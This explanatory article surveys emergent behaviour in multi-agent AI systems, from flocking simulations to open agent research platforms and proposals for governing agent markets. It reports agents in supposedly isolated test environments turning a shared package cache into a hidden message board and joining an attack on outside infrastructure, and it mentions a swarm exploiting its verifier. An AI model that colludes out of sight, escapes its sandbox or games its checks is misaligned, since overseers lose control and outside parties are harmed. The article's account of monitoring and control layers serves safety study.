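# Designing distributed AI systems for useful emergent behaviour, and the risks of doing so

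## What emergent behaviour is in a system of many AI agents

A multi-agent AI system is a group of programs, called agents, that act in the same environment, often on the same task. Each agent takes actions over many steps towards a goal, and most agents today run on a language model. In a distributed architecture, many agents share the work, each acts on partial information, and no single component determines the result. Such groups can show emergent behaviour, meaning patterns that arise from the agents' interaction and that no agent was instructed to produce. Some designers try to prevent emergent behaviour, while others build systems in the hope of getting it, since a group that organises itself might find a division of labour or a solution that no designer would have thought to specify.

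### A flock from three rules

The standard example is older than language models and comes from computer animation. Reynolds (1987), in *Flocks, Herds, and Schools*, wanted to animate a flock of birds without scripting the path of every bird, which is tedious work and hard to revise. He gave each simulated bird, or "boid", the same three rules, in falling order of priority:

1. Collision avoidance: avoid collisions with nearby flockmates.
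2. Velocity matching: try to match the speed and heading of nearby flockmates.
3. Flock centering: try to stay close to nearby flockmates.

The third rule's name is misleading, because the "centre" that a boid steers towards is the average position of the boids within a small sphere around it, with closer neighbours counting for more. So none of the rules refers to the flock as a whole, including its shape, size or direction. Yet boids released near one another soon head the same way at about the same speed. Small flocks merge into larger ones, and a large flock can split to pass an obstacle. Splitting needs no rule of its own, because the boids on each side of the obstacle stay with the neighbours they have there.

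In an earlier version of Reynolds's simulation, every boid steered towards the centre of the entire flock. This made the flocking worse, because a widely scattered flock converged on that one point all at once. He concluded that the motion people recognise as flocking depends on each boid having a limited, local view. He admits that the success of such a simulation is hard to measure objectively, and part of his evidence is that viewers immediately recognise a flock.

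The model was never entirely hands-off, though. Each rule issues a request to accelerate in some direction, and taking the average of the requests worked tolerably until two urgent ones pointed opposite ways, cancelled out and let the boid fly on into a wall. A strict order of priority fixed that. To make the flock arrive on cue, he also passed every boid a common target point, which an animator could move along the desired path. Even so, he often did not know how a run would turn out, although everything after the randomised start was deterministic and repeatable. (Working backwards, from a wanted group behaviour to local rules that yield it, is harder still.)

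### Weak and strong emergence

*Weak Emergence* (Bedau, 1997) explains how a system can be fully determined by simple rules and still surprise the person who wrote them, and most of this subject builds on that explanation. It defines weak emergence for a system S made of parts. The system's microdynamic D is the rule by which the parts change from one moment to the next. Its external conditions are the starting state and anything that later enters from outside or happens by chance. A macrostate P is a property of the whole that consists entirely of facts about the parts. P is weakly emergent if and only if one can derive P from D and the external conditions, but only by simulation, which means applying the rule step by step and looking at what happens.

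His main illustration is the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway devised. It runs on a grid of cells, each alive or dead. At each step, a dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours are alive. A living cell survives if two or three neighbours are alive, and otherwise dies. One starting pattern of five living cells, the R pentomino, throws off debris in all directions as it develops. Nobody knows how to work out from the rule and the five cells whether it will grow for ever without running it. When it is run, it settles after 1,103 steps into a stable state that fits in a region of 51 by 109 cells.

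No general shortcut exists for predicting how patterns in Life will develop. Conway showed that some patterns in Life can carry out any computation, so a method that could decide whether any starting pattern eventually settles down could also decide whether any computer program eventually stops. Mathematicians have proved that no method can decide this for every program.

For Bedau, the need for simulation is a mathematical fact about the system, so even a calculator of unlimited speed would have to go through the steps. He concedes that this is usually unproven, including for the R pentomino, and relies on empirical support instead. Engineers can use a looser version, in which the behaviour of the whole follows from the parts in principle, but people can find it in practice only by running or simulating the system. In *Strengthening Weak Emergence*, Berenstain also requires the macrostates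 to be compressible, meaning that a description of them can be shorter than a full listing. This condition is worth keeping because without it, unpredictable random flicker on a screen would count as emergent, just as a flock does.

Strong emergence is a much bolder claim. Chalmers (2002), in *Varieties of Emergence*, applies the term to phenomena that nobody could deduce, even in principle, from all the truths about the lower level. He thinks there is exactly one clear case, consciousness. (He also has a definition of weak emergence, as what is merely unexpected given the lower-level principles. On that definition a pattern may stop being emergent once people get used to it, whereas on Bedau's it does not.)

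Weak emergence is enough for designing AI systems, because a group of agents is a computation. Each step follows from the one before, given the models, the prompts, the replies from outside tools and the random draws, so someone with a complete record could in principle replay the run. If a hundred trading agents produce a crash that no one intended, the explanation will be long but will not require new laws of nature.

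Engineers can also study weakly emergent behaviour statistically. Nobody can tell whether a given random Life grid will soon produce a glider, a small pattern that travels across the grid, without running it. But anyone can run many random grids and count how many produce one, which gives a simple statistical law. A designer can run a group of agents a thousand times in the same way. However, such a law holds only for the conditions of the runs. Bedau points out that predicting an open system requires knowing in advance everything that will enter it, and agents that browse the web or deal with customers are among the most open kinds of software.

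### Unprogrammed, unpredicted, unwanted

People call behaviour emergent because nobody programmed it, because nobody predicted it, or, when something has gone wrong, because nobody wanted it. Treating these three meanings as the same causes much confusion.

A behaviour is unprogrammed, in the sense that matters for the definition of emergent behaviour, if no agent's instructions call for it, even if the designer hoped for it. Chalmers (1990), in a newsgroup post titled *Thoughts on emergence*, proposed a slightly different test, which counts interesting properties that are not included in the designer's goals. That seems too narrow here. A flock was the goal of the boid model, so by this test the flock would not be emergent, and aiming for useful emergent behaviour would be a contradiction.

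Whether a behaviour is predictable depends on who is observing it and what they have already seen. The same post borrows the writer Douglas Hofstadter's example of an operating system that becomes overloaded at around 35 users, although the number 35 isn't part of its design. The first overload may well surprise the system's operators, but after a few weeks any of them could forecast the next one, even though the behaviour is still unprogrammed and unwanted.

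The boids show that whether emergent behaviour is unwanted has little to do with whether it is surprising. Reynolds writes that not knowing what the flock would do was part of its charm, but that the surprises became annoying as deadlines approached. The scattered flock's rush to its own centre was unwanted even though each boid followed its rule exactly. Beneficial emergence is emergent behaviour that serves the purposes of the people for whom the system was built, whether or not anyone predicted it.

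More test runs can turn an unpredicted behaviour into a predicted one, but if the behaviour is unwanted, someone has to change the system to correct it.

### What a designer can choose

Since nobody writes the group's behaviour directly, a designer has to work through the things that shape it. Imagine that a firm sets six language-model agents to find out why its website slows down every evening. They share a message board and a library of files, where they keep notes, measurements and scripts. The firm has five kinds of choice to make:

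- The agents themselves. van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, describe an agent of this kind as a language model plus a harness, the code that builds the prompts, calls outside tools and keeps track of the agent's state. All six may share one model and one prompt, or they may differ.
- The shared environment, here the board and the library. Entries may carry their author's name or be anonymous, and they may last for ever or expire.
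- The topology, or who can send information to whom. Every agent may read every post, or all posts may go through one agent in the middle.
- The way work is assigned. An orchestrator, an agent that hands out tasks and combines the results, can do it, or the agents can pick tasks from an open list. A large group of similar agents that coordinate without a fixed hierarchy is a swarm.
- The incentives. An agent may score points for each hypothesis it closes, or only if the website gets faster.

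Suppose now that one agent tests the database briefly, finds nothing, and saves a file named "ruled out" with the database as its first entry. The other five read the file before they pick their next task, so they skip the database and add entries of their own. Within the hour the group has a way of dividing tasks that no prompt specified, and it avoids a lot of duplicate work. But if the test was wrong and the database is at fault, the file keeps all six agents away from the answer. A points system that rewards closed hypotheses would make hasty entries more likely. Routing the message board through an orchestrator wouldn't help much, because the library would still connect every agent to every other.

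### Coordination through traces

The "ruled out" file is a case of stigmergy, which is coordination through traces left in a shared environment. Ants are the textbook example. An ant lays a chemical trail on its way home from food, and other ants follow the trail and strengthen it without sending each other messages. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists counterparts for language-model agents, including shared documents, code repositories and task queues. *Ledger-State Stigmergy* (2026) summarises an account by the systems theorist Francis Heylighen, who breaks stigmergy into an agent that acts, a medium in which traces persist, the trace, and a rule that links traces to later actions. In the website example, the rule is the agents' habit of checking the library before starting something new.

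Language models fit this arrangement well. According to *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Systems via Pressure Fields and Temporal Decay* (2026), older kinds of agent needed a purpose-built set of possible actions for each domain. A language model can propose a change to a timetable or a piece of code from a local description of what is wrong, without seeing the whole.

*Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) shows that agents can coordinate without being told to. Four agents each received a short arithmetic task and access to a store where they could save values under a name. The prompts presented the store as an aid to the agent's own work and never mentioned other agents. Two of the tasks were halves of one problem. In one run, an agent had to add up the digits of 861298 and multiply the sum, C_B, by a number it did not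 have, C_A. Another agent could compute C_A from the digits of 659838 but needed C_B. The two agents saved their values, 34 and 39, in the store. Each then listed the store's contents again, found a name that matched the symbol missing from its task, read the value and submitted the right answer, 1326.

Replacing the shared store with private ones, and changing nothing else, reduced joint success from 49 of 50 runs to none. In a second version of the experiment, which another researcher had built independently, it fell from 47 of 50 to none. When one sentence in the prompt told the agents to check their workspace again before submitting, agents running on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra read one another's entries in 50 of 50 runs. Without that sentence, they did so in 1 of 50, in both versions. They still looked at the store once, at the start, when it was empty.

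The set-up was favourable, since the tasks themselves supplied the matching names. Abrahamsson and colleagues are also careful to say that a read across agents need not be purposeful. In the same run an agent with an unrelated task opened an entry that another agent had overwritten, judged the value wrong and ignored it. And some models never saved a partial result, so there was nothing for a partner to find. What the experiment does establish is that an ordinary line about good working habits, with no reference to a group, can decide whether a group forms. (Whether the members of a group jointly carry information that none of them carries singly, which researchers call synergy, takes separate tests.)

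The researchers in this case had designed the tasks to allow coordination, and it did no harm. In July 2026, agents in supposedly isolated test environments at OpenAI found traces of one another in a shared cache of software packages and turned part of it into a message board. Again, nobody had intended the store to be used for communication. In an investigation cited by Abrahamsson and colleagues, the evaluation organisation METR counted roughly 1,200 agents on the board, of which roughly 700 took part in an attack on the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

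All of this is collective emergence, in which a group does things its members were not told to do. Researchers also use the term "emergent abilities" for skills that smaller models seem to lack and that appear as models grow. That claim concerns the size of a single model and is disputed, while collective emergence can occur among agents whose underlying models never change.

Designers hold three main views on what to do about emergent behaviour. Some would let agents interact openly and let useful behaviour arise, some would steer the group with rules and markets, and some would keep the whole system bounded and predictable. They disagree about whether anyone can specify a collective outcome in advance, whether groups achieve more than their members do alone, whether well-behaved agents make a well-behaved group, whether shared communication makes groups safer, and whether people can oversee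 behaviour that nobody predicted.

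## The case for letting useful behaviour arise from open interaction

A designer who gives each agent a fixed role is guessing how a problem divides up before anyone has solved it. In the website example, the firm might appoint a database expert, a network expert and a tester, and then find that the slowdown comes from an evening backup that none of the three roles covers. People who favour open interaction would instead supply an environment to work in, feedback on results and a varied set of agents, and let the agents find out who should do what.

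Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2026) argue for open interaction in *Harnessing the Collective Intelligence of AI Agents in the Wild for New Discoveries*. They write that for a discovery problem "an optimal collaboration structure is usually unknown a-priori", so a system that needs one in advance may well lock in a poor one. They also note that researchers have historically built on one another's failed attempts and half-finished constructions, whereas most AI discovery systems start each run from scratch and leave little that another system can use. A public record lets later agents carry on where earlier ones stopped, so a search can outlast any single agent's run. Agents that different people have built on different models also bring different knowledge to the search.

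The claim is that when nobody knows the right plan, many visible attempts will beat one plan made beforehand. This can be true even if groups of agents are not wiser than single agents in general.

### How EinsteinArena works

Bianchi and colleagues put the idea into practice on March 19, 2026, when they opened EinsteinArena, a public platform where AI agents work on unsolved mathematical problems. It had 15 problems in May 2026, all of them optimisation problems taken from earlier work with AlphaEvolve, a coding agent from Google DeepMind. Anyone may send an agent, and the owners do not have to identify themselves. An agent takes part as follows:

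1. It registers by solving a small computational puzzle, which is cheap to do once and expensive to do thousands of times. This keeps out spam.
2. It chooses a problem and downloads the verifier, a program that checks whether a submission is valid and gives it a score. The agent can run the verifier on its own machine as often as it likes.
3. It looks at the leaderboard, which lists each agent's best score, and can download the best solutions so far.
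4. It reads the problem's forum and may post there. Failed attempts and unfinished ideas go on the forum, since the leaderboard has no place for them.
5. It submits a solution, and the platform runs the verifier on it. To take first place, a solution must beat the current best by a minimum margin, so that rounding differences cannot reshuffle the top of the table.

The designers fixed the environment and the incentives and let every agent see every public post, but they left the division of labour open, with no orchestrator to assign work. Some agents only submit solutions, while others spend much of their effort on discussion.

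By May 2026, Bianchi and colleagues had counted new records on 11 of the 15 problems. The gains vary a lot in size. On a problem the mathematician Paul Erdős posed about overlapping sets, the best score fell from 0.380876 to 0.380871 (lower is better), and another AI system has since done slightly better.

The paper's abstract describes all 11 results as better than any previous human or AI solution, which looks too strong for at least one of them. In that task, agents raised the lower bound on a quantity from the prime number theorem from AlphaEvolve's 0.92129 to 0.99490. But the paper says its team picked the task partly because people already had much better solutions, and mathematicians proved in 1896 that the quantity is exactly 1. The task's verifier also checks a constraint at only ten million randomly drawn points, so passing it is strong evidence that a solution is valid, but not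 proof.

### From 593 spheres to 604

The best-documented record concerns the kissing number, which is the largest number of equal spheres that can touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. It is 6 in two dimensions and 12 in three. Nobody knows the kissing number in 11 dimensions, but any valid arrangement of N spheres proves that it is at least N. The record stood at 582 for about 40 years before Mikhail Ganzhinov raised it to 592. AlphaEvolve then raised it to 593, as *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) reports.

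EinsteinArena asked for 594. An arrangement is either valid or invalid, and a verifier that answered only yes or no would tell an agent nothing about whether it was getting closer. So the platform scored the amount of overlap instead. If the spheres have radius 1 and their centres x₁, x₂, … lie at distance 2 from the origin, two spheres do not overlap as long as their centres are at least 2 apart. The score adds up the shortfall over all pairs:

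C = Σ max(0, 2 − ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖), summed over all pairs i < j.

A score of zero means a valid arrangement. Bianchi and colleagues reconstruct the search roughly as follows:

1. An agent called CHRONOS made a series of small improvements to early submissions, which stayed far from zero.
2. An agent called Gradient found a different arrangement, with a score of 0.156. Several agents, CHRONOS among them, polished it for a long time without changing its basic geometry.
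3. An agent called alpha_omega_agents submitted a new kind of arrangement that scored 0.0119.
4. CHRONOS, alpha_omega_agents and a third agent, KawaiiCorgi, refined the new arrangement and cut the remaining overlap by many orders of magnitude.
5. KawaiiCorgi noticed that the official score was awkward to optimise directly. It switched to a smoother substitute, a sum of squares that standard least-squares methods can handle, and the overlap fell from about 10⁻¹⁰ to 10⁻⁵⁰.
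6. The same agent saw that most inner products between the centres (a measure of the angle between them) were very close to whole numbers such as −2, 0 and 1. It adjusted the arrangement to make them exact, which gave a provably valid set of 594 spheres.

The people running the platform also had to rebuild the verifier to calculate with 80 digits, because the differences between valid and invalid arrangements had become smaller than ordinary computer arithmetic can represent.

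Agents found the other ten spheres in a different way. Bianchi and colleagues write that, after the 594 result, "we had agents build on their result". The whole-number trick raised the count to 600 fairly easily. An agent then compared the arrangements from 594 to 600 and found that they all shared the same 496 points. It kept those points and searched for a better way to fill the remaining space, this time allowing coordinates that involve the square root of 2. This added 108 points, bringing the total to 604. Twelve of the new points use only the last three coordinates, and the other 96 combine those three with a pair of the first eight.

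Agents interacting in public on an open platform found the first of the eleven spheres that took a kissing number construction from 593 to 604. The other ten came from a directed project, in which the research team set agents to extend that result. *Large-Scale Autonomous Discovery of Kissing Number Constructions* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) attributes the whole increase to autonomous agents building on one another's discoveries, which gives the open platform too much credit. The first step may well have been the hardest, though, since its methods carried over to the later ones.

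### What a control would have shown

Bianchi and colleagues conclude that the largest gains came from interaction between agents, and that no agent found the new solutions alone. The record of submissions makes this plausible, because KawaiiCorgi began from an arrangement another agent had published and would otherwise have had to find its own.

However, they report no runs in which the same agents attacked the same problems without seeing each other's work, so other explanations remain possible. Many agents making separate attempts will sometimes succeed where one agent fails. KawaiiCorgi may have been a very good agent. The agents may also have run on stronger models than AlphaEvolve used.

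A useful control would give three groups the same agents, verifier and computing budget. Agents in the first group would work privately, those in the second would see each other's solutions, and those in the third would see each other's solutions and also have a forum. If the private group reached 594 as often as the others, the gain would have come from the number of attempts. If the second group did as well as the third, the discussion would have added little. Each group would need many runs, because a leap like the one from 0.156 to 0.0119 could be luck. The private-store runs by Abrahamsson and colleagues were a control of this kind, but they used a puzzle that no agent could solve alone.

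The family tree of submissions cannot replace such a control. Bianchi and colleagues built the tree by describing each kissing-number submission with 140 numerical features and measuring how similar the submissions were. An earlier submission by a different agent could count as a parent if its similarity to the later one reached 0.48, a cutoff the researchers chose by hand. If two agents independently arrived at the same arrangement, their submissions would therefore look like parent and child.

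Closed systems also set records. Yang and colleagues used Qiushi Engine, a multi-agent research system belonging to a single team at Zhejiang University, to work on kissing numbers in other dimensions. In September 2026 they reported new lower bounds in 19 dimensions between 25 and 55, with gains ranging from one sphere in dimension 25 to 8,736 in dimension 43. These results can't be compared directly with EinsteinArena's because the dimensions differ, but they show that progress on problems of this kind does not depend on an open community.

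### Agents that publish what they need

EinsteinArena lets agents find their own tasks within a given problem. *Autonomous Agents Coordinating Distributed Discovery Through Emergent Artifact Exchange* (Wang, Marom and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that goes further by letting agents create tasks for one another. The system, from March 2026, combines ScienceClaw, which gives each agent a scientific profile and access to more than 300 research tools, with Infinite, a platform where agents publish and discuss findings.

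Suppose an agent with a background in genetics is studying a mutation and lacks the structure of the protein involved. It saves its results so far and adds a note listing the data it needs. The note goes into an index that all agents can read. An agent with protein tools finds the note and, without being assigned the job, runs the analysis and saves the result, along with a record of the earlier results it used. This is stigmergy again, except that the trace is an explicit request.

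Wang and colleagues' system ranks requests using a formula they call "pressure". A request ranks higher if few agents have answered it, if many agents share it, or if it has waited a long time, and slightly higher if it comes late in a long chain of results. When at least two compatible results could feed the same tool, the system merges them into one new result with several parents. A separate program looks for duplicated analyses, dead ends and contradictions, and prunes, splits or merges the chains accordingly.

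Wang and colleagues describe four investigations. In one, agents looked for peptides (short chains of amino acids) that would bind to SSTR2, a receptor for the hormone somatostatin. Agents working independently used structural analysis, evolutionary evidence and protein language models, and their findings converged. In another, nine agents with backgrounds in biology, materials science and music made a shared map of resonance across the three fields, which Wang and colleagues say no agent from a single field could have built.

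"Convergence" can mean two things here: the software merging results whenever their formats fit the same tool, or separate lines of evidence agreeing. Agreement is much stronger evidence than a merge, but only to the extent that the lines are independent, and agents that answer each other's requests and read the same index can pick up each other's mistakes. Wang and colleagues write that a merged result could not exist without coordination. This is true by definition, because a merged result is one with several contributors, but it does not show that the result is better than what a single agent with all the tools would have found.

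People also control more of the system than the phrase "without central coordination" suggests. The designers wrote the pressure formula, which ranks requests in the same way for every agent, and people can redirect an investigation while it runs.

### Sharing beliefs and growing societies

The neuroscientist Karl Friston and colleagues propose "ecosystems of intelligence", in which agents share beliefs through a common protocol. The proposal builds on active inference, a theory in which an agent keeps a model of its world and acts to reduce its uncertainty. The website example shows why sharing beliefs might be better than sharing conclusions. The agent wrote in the file only that the database was "ruled out". If it had written that, after a two-minute test, there was still a 20% chance that the database was at fault, another agent could have combined that estimate with its own evidence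 and perhaps decided to run a longer test.

For this to work, all the agents must mean the same thing by "database" and "20%", which is the purpose of the common protocol. Agents must also avoid counting evidence twice. If one agent's estimate reaches another both directly and through a third, the receiver may treat one short test as two independent ones. So the protocol would have to carry the origin of each belief as well as its strength.

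Mala's proposal for an "Emergent Agent Civilisation" is more ambitious. It treats teams with designed roles as one stage on the way to self-organising societies of generally capable agents. Mala borrows the biologist Stuart Kauffman's idea of the "adjacent possible", in which only some new things are within reach at any moment, but each one that appears brings others within reach. For example, an agent that builds a storehouse makes trade possible, and once agents trade, rules about trade become useful. On this account, pressure from the environment leads agents to organise, and the growing complexity of the group makes its members more capable.

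Mala offers six design principles for such systems, and his first evidence is a simulation of 12 agents over 70 time steps. Without prompts specifying what to build, the agents produced 60 lasting structures and 12 innovations. They also specialised in different kinds of work, and all adopted a form of self-government. Their "wellbeing" score rose to 0.998.

However, the prompts gave the agents needs modelled on Abraham Maslow's hierarchy, presented as feelings. In a comparison run with only survival and social drives, agents built nothing. That comparison is hard to interpret, because its agents had already made 89 failed attempts to build something. Mala also fixed bugs and changed the world's parameters between segments of the main run. So the agents chose what to make, but he supplied their motive for making things and adjusted the world until they could. One simulation with so many changes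 cannot show what each of the six principles contributes, or whether all six are necessary.

### Five levers

The designers of these systems leave the division of labour alone and work on the conditions around it. They mostly reach for the same five levers:

- Diversity. Agents that think alike will tend to repeat each other's work. EinsteinArena gets variety from its many owners, and ScienceClaw writes it into the agents' profiles.
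- Local information. An agent that sees the front-runner's work immediately may just follow it. In Station, a simulated research community that Du and Chung (2026), in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, describe, each new agent spends its first 20 time steps without access to the others or their findings. EinsteinArena has no such restriction, and its agents did spend a long time polishing Gradient's arrangement, though nobody has tested whether the openness was the reason.
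- Shared memory. Leaderboards, forums and indexes let an agent continue work that another agent started.
- Selection. Something has to determine which traces last. Jones and Hauert (2026), in *Emergent Culture in Minimal LLM Systems*, gave groups of three agents a shared text store whose contents decay, which puts evolutionary pressure on what the agents write. The agents kept no context of their own from one turn to the next, yet cooperated spontaneously.
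- Feedback. Scores, votes and answered requests tell agents which directions are worth more effort.

One design choice can weaken the benefits of another. The more agents read from a shared memory, the more alike their ideas are likely to become, which can reduce the diversity that made the memory valuable. Bianchi and colleagues worry that feedback from a public leaderboard may likewise draw agents towards quick gains in score and away from promising directions that take longer to produce results.

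### An open route to a fixed goal

The main objection to this evidence is that its clearest successes had a reliable verifier. On the kissing-number problem, the agents chose their own methods, partners and division of labour, but they could not choose what counted as success. A score of zero meant a valid arrangement, which was exactly what the researchers wanted. EinsteinArena therefore shows that people can let agents decide how to reach a goal when people have fixed that goal and can easily check whether the agents have reached it.

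Most work that people would like to hand to groups of agents is harder to check than mathematics. The firm with the slow website could score its agents on loading time, but the site might speed up because fewer customers visited. Even in mathematics, Bianchi and colleagues had to keep strengthening their verifiers against invalid solutions and numerical errors because agents optimise so hard against the score. Elsewhere, a swarm of 100 agents working on mathematics exploited its verifier. Bianchi and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not establish how well the platform would work in other fields.

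Du and Chung provide the best evidence so far that open interaction can be useful without a running score. They gave Station's agents the main question and experimental materials from each of three recent machine-learning papers. They withheld the findings and cut off internet access. One question was whether an AI system trained to play a box-pushing game forms internal plans. Six agents running on models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic chose their own directions, ran experiments, wrote to each other and published papers in an internal archive. Before the runs, the researchers split each original paper's findings into 10 to 12 parts. Afterwards, a GPT-5.5 agent judged how many of those parts Station's final reports contained.

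The reports recovered 62.7% of the findings on average. Codex Multiagent-v2, in which one lead agent delegates to others, recovered 15.4%, and versions of AI Scientist-v2, which also coordinates its research centrally, recovered between 14.4% and 20.6%. All the systems had the same experiment time. They differed in much more than who assigned the work, though. Each AI Scientist-v2 run used only one of the three models that Station combined, for instance, and Station had its own archive, lifespans and reflection sessions. The size of the gap therefore says little about how much open interaction contributed. (Chung is also a co-author of the original paper on the box-pushing game.)

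Du and Chung also constrained the agents, fearing that without a score to guide them they would drift towards easy questions and treat them as important. A supervisor agent required the others to propose a direction and stay with it for a set period, and every agent had to stop at intervals to assess whether a human researcher would find its work worthwhile. Removing both mechanisms cut recovery on the box-pushing question from 75.8% to 57.9%. That was still well above the 19.2% reached by the best of the other systems on that question, but the best results came from open interaction with some rules.

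Two further studies had no original paper to match. One concerned "subliminal learning", in which a model passes on a trait, such as a liking for cats, through training data that seems unrelated to it. Station's agents made several findings that human researchers also reported after the models' knowledge cutoff. They also found a way to restore the transfer in a case where it had failed, and Du and Chung believe this method is new. With no verifier to screen the agents' output throughout, people picked out the interesting findings by hand at the end.

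The agents most clearly lacked that judgement. Du and Chung asked an author of the box-pushing paper to rate 24 of the agents' research proposals that did not overlap with the paper's findings, and the author gave 75% of them 1 or 2 points out of 5. Station did worst, at 41.9%, on a question about how a type of neural network represents the passage of time. Its agents often tried to improve the network's memory, which they could measure, and paid less attention to explaining how it remembers and forgets.

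## The case for steering collective behaviour with rules and markets

EinsteinArena and Station each had an operator who chose the problems and could change the rules at any time. Many agents will meet in places with no such operator. A shopper's agent, for example, will haggle with a shop's agent that has a different owner, model and aims. People who favour steering think these agents will form habits, alliances and divisions of labour whether or not anyone wants them to, so designers should work on the rules under which the agents meet.

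Bariach and Law (2026) make the case with a story in *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*. A hundred fishing boats leave harbour and get a radio warning to turn back because there are whales ahead. Ninety turn back with empty holds, while the other ten carry on and come home with a catch. The ninety captains now have less reason to turn back next time. Making them more considerate would not help, but a harbourmaster who confiscated the ten boats' catch might.

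Bariach and Law use "unruly swarms" for populations of agents whose interactions produce behaviour that aligning each agent individually (getting it to act as people intend) does not make predictable. They compare the agents' situation to the philosopher Thomas Hobbes's state of nature, in which people live in constant strife because no common power keeps order. Hobbes wanted people to give up some of their freedom to a sovereign, rather than to become better people. Bariach and Law still consider training safe agents essential, but they point out that people also have norms, reputations and laws that give them reasons for restraint, and that agents do not have these yet.

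Forbidding agents to organise may not work either. Törnberg (2026) notes in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* that informal conventions develop alongside formal rules in any institution, and sometimes undermine them. OpenAI's supposedly isolated agents developed conventions after they began using a package cache as a message board.

### A patchwork of narrower agents

Researchers at Google DeepMind have worked out this view in the most detail. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) begins with how artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do any task humans routinely do, might first appear. Most safety methods assume that one developer will build AGI as a single system and can test it before release. Under the paper's "patchwork AGI hypothesis", general ability may instead appear first in a network of agents, none of which is general on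 its own.

A group of AI agents can produce a financial report even if no single agent could. Agent A, an orchestrator, asks agent B to search for market news and company filings. Agent C extracts the revenue and income figures from the filings, agent D runs code to find trends, and A writes the summary. With enough agents and enough kinds of skill, a group working this way might be able to do most of the tasks people do.

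Tomašev and colleagues' main argument is economic. A top model is too expensive for most tasks, so firms buy cheaper specialised agents and route each task to a suitable one. Common communication protocols make it easier for agents to find and hire each other. The network could reach general ability gradually, or suddenly when someone introduces a better orchestrator. Since a network has no release date, people might not notice for some time. Tomašev and colleagues suggest watching for groups of agents that routinely solve tasks no member could solve alone.

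One argument for the hypothesis has weakened. Tomašev and colleagues point to the patchy skills of individual models, most of which, they write, could handle only software tasks that take a person less than three hours. METR (2026), in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, has since put one model, Claude Mythos Preview, at 16 hours or more. Faster improvement in single models makes it more likely that one of them will become general before any network does. The cost argument holds up better, because firms would still send easy work to cheap agents. The proposed safeguards do not depend on the hypothesis, since groups of limited agents can already collude or fail to coordinate.

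### Four layers of defence

Tomašev and colleagues propose four layers of protection, on the assumption that no single measure will be enough:

1. Market design sets the rules, incentives and barriers under which agents deal with each other.
2. Baseline agent safety sets entry requirements for each agent. It must resist manipulation, run in its own sandbox and stop when an authorised person tells it to, along with any work it has delegated to other agents.
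3. Monitoring and oversight cover what the rules did not foresee. Software tracks risk indicators, independent human overseers can intervene, and specialists attack the system to find its weaknesses.
4. Regulation adds legal liability, technical standards, compulsory insurance, limits on concentrated power and international coordination.

The layers help most if they fail for different reasons. If each of the four misses one attack in ten and their failures are unrelated, one attack in 10,000 gets through. If all four miss the same attacks, one in ten gets through. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that their framework requires the layers' failures to be largely uncorrelated, which is hard to achieve when language models may serve as traders, judges and monitors.

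The market-design layer is the most distinctive, and has ten mechanisms:

1. Insulation. Agents trade in an environment separate from the open internet, real financial systems and critical infrastructure. Data comes in through vetted gateways, and people check outputs such as payments before they take effect outside. This should keep dangerous capabilities in and manipulators out.
2. Incentive alignment. Agents earn more for following safety rules and pay for the costs they impose on others. Otherwise careless agents could undercut careful ones, or flood the market with cheap requests.
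3. Transparency. A tamper-proof ledger records actions and decisions. When many agents each contribute a little to some harm, investigators can trace it back to the decision that started it.
4. Circuit breakers. Automatic limits apply when, for example, the number of transactions suddenly jumps. They may raise costs for a few agents or pause all non-essential activity, so that a failure cannot spread faster than people can react.
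5. Identity. Each agent has an unforgeable identifier that links it to a legally responsible owner, and so does any agent that it creates. Without this, an owner could disown an agent that had done harm.
6. Reputation and trust. Agents that break trust lose access. Before a high-stakes task, an agent deposits a bond, which it forfeits if an independent AI overseer finds malice or negligence. Other software looks for signs of price-fixing. The targets are repeat offenders and collusion.
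7. Smart contracts. These are programs that release payment only if the work meets the agreed terms, including limits on data and computing power. They remove the reward for finishing a task by forbidden means. Where code cannot assess the result, an AI judge would have to, and agents might try to manipulate the judge.
8. Roles and access controls. A data-analysis agent can reach only the tools and records that its role requires, which limits the damage if it misbehaves.
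9. Environmental safety. Filters remove malicious instructions that attackers have hidden in web pages or shared databases, where agents might read and obey them.
10. Controls on runaway intelligence. Barriers between sub-markets prevent, say, agents that run code from calling agents that hold data directly. If a group starts creating new agents very quickly, or its test scores leap, the system quarantines it and caps its resources. The fear is a collective that improves itself faster than anyone can control it.

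Much depends on how such fees are designed. An agent that fills a shared database with repetitive text makes searches worse for everybody but pays almost nothing. Tomašev and colleagues would charge it a high fee for an entry that is 95% redundant and a low fee for something new and verifiable. But in the website example, the harmful entry, which wrongly ruled out the database, was new. A fee based on similarity alone would have been low for that entry and would have discouraged the repeat tests that could have exposed it. Tomašev and colleagues concede that redundancy is sometimes desirable, and that such a fee would need a measure of information value for each type of problem.

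They also argue that a market may be easier to govern than a single very capable system, because regulators can observe transactions between agents more easily than the reasoning inside one model. This is probably the best argument for steering, but it depends on the agents dealing with each other through recorded channels, which the agents in OpenAI's package cache did not use.

### Ostrom's principles and the artificial commons

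A commons is a resource that many parties can use and that each use depletes or degrades. *Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment*, a position paper by Guzman Piedrahita, Jin and colleagues, argues that computing power, public databases and open-source code are becoming "artificial commons" for AI agents. Suppose the six website agents share a test server, and every test delays all the others. An agent that runs one more test gets the whole benefit but bears only about a sixth of the delay. If each agent tries to find the fault as fast as it can, the server may jam, even though every agent has done what the firm asked. The paper concludes that such groups need deliberately designed institutions as well as aligned members. It classifies possible mechanisms, from sanctions to social norms, and sets out a research agenda.

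In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied the human version of this problem in communities that had shared fisheries, forests and irrigation systems for generations without handing them over to the state or splitting them into private property. The arrangements that lasted tended to share eight features. The right-hand column applies each one to the six agents and their server.

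| Ostrom's principle | A version for the six agents |
|---|---|
| Clear boundaries around the resource and its users | Only these six agents hold keys to the server |
| Rules that suit local conditions | Stricter limits in the evening, when the website is busy |
| A say for users in changing the rules | Agents can propose new limits, and staff decide |
| Monitoring by people who answer to the users | A log of every agent's tests, open to the whole group |
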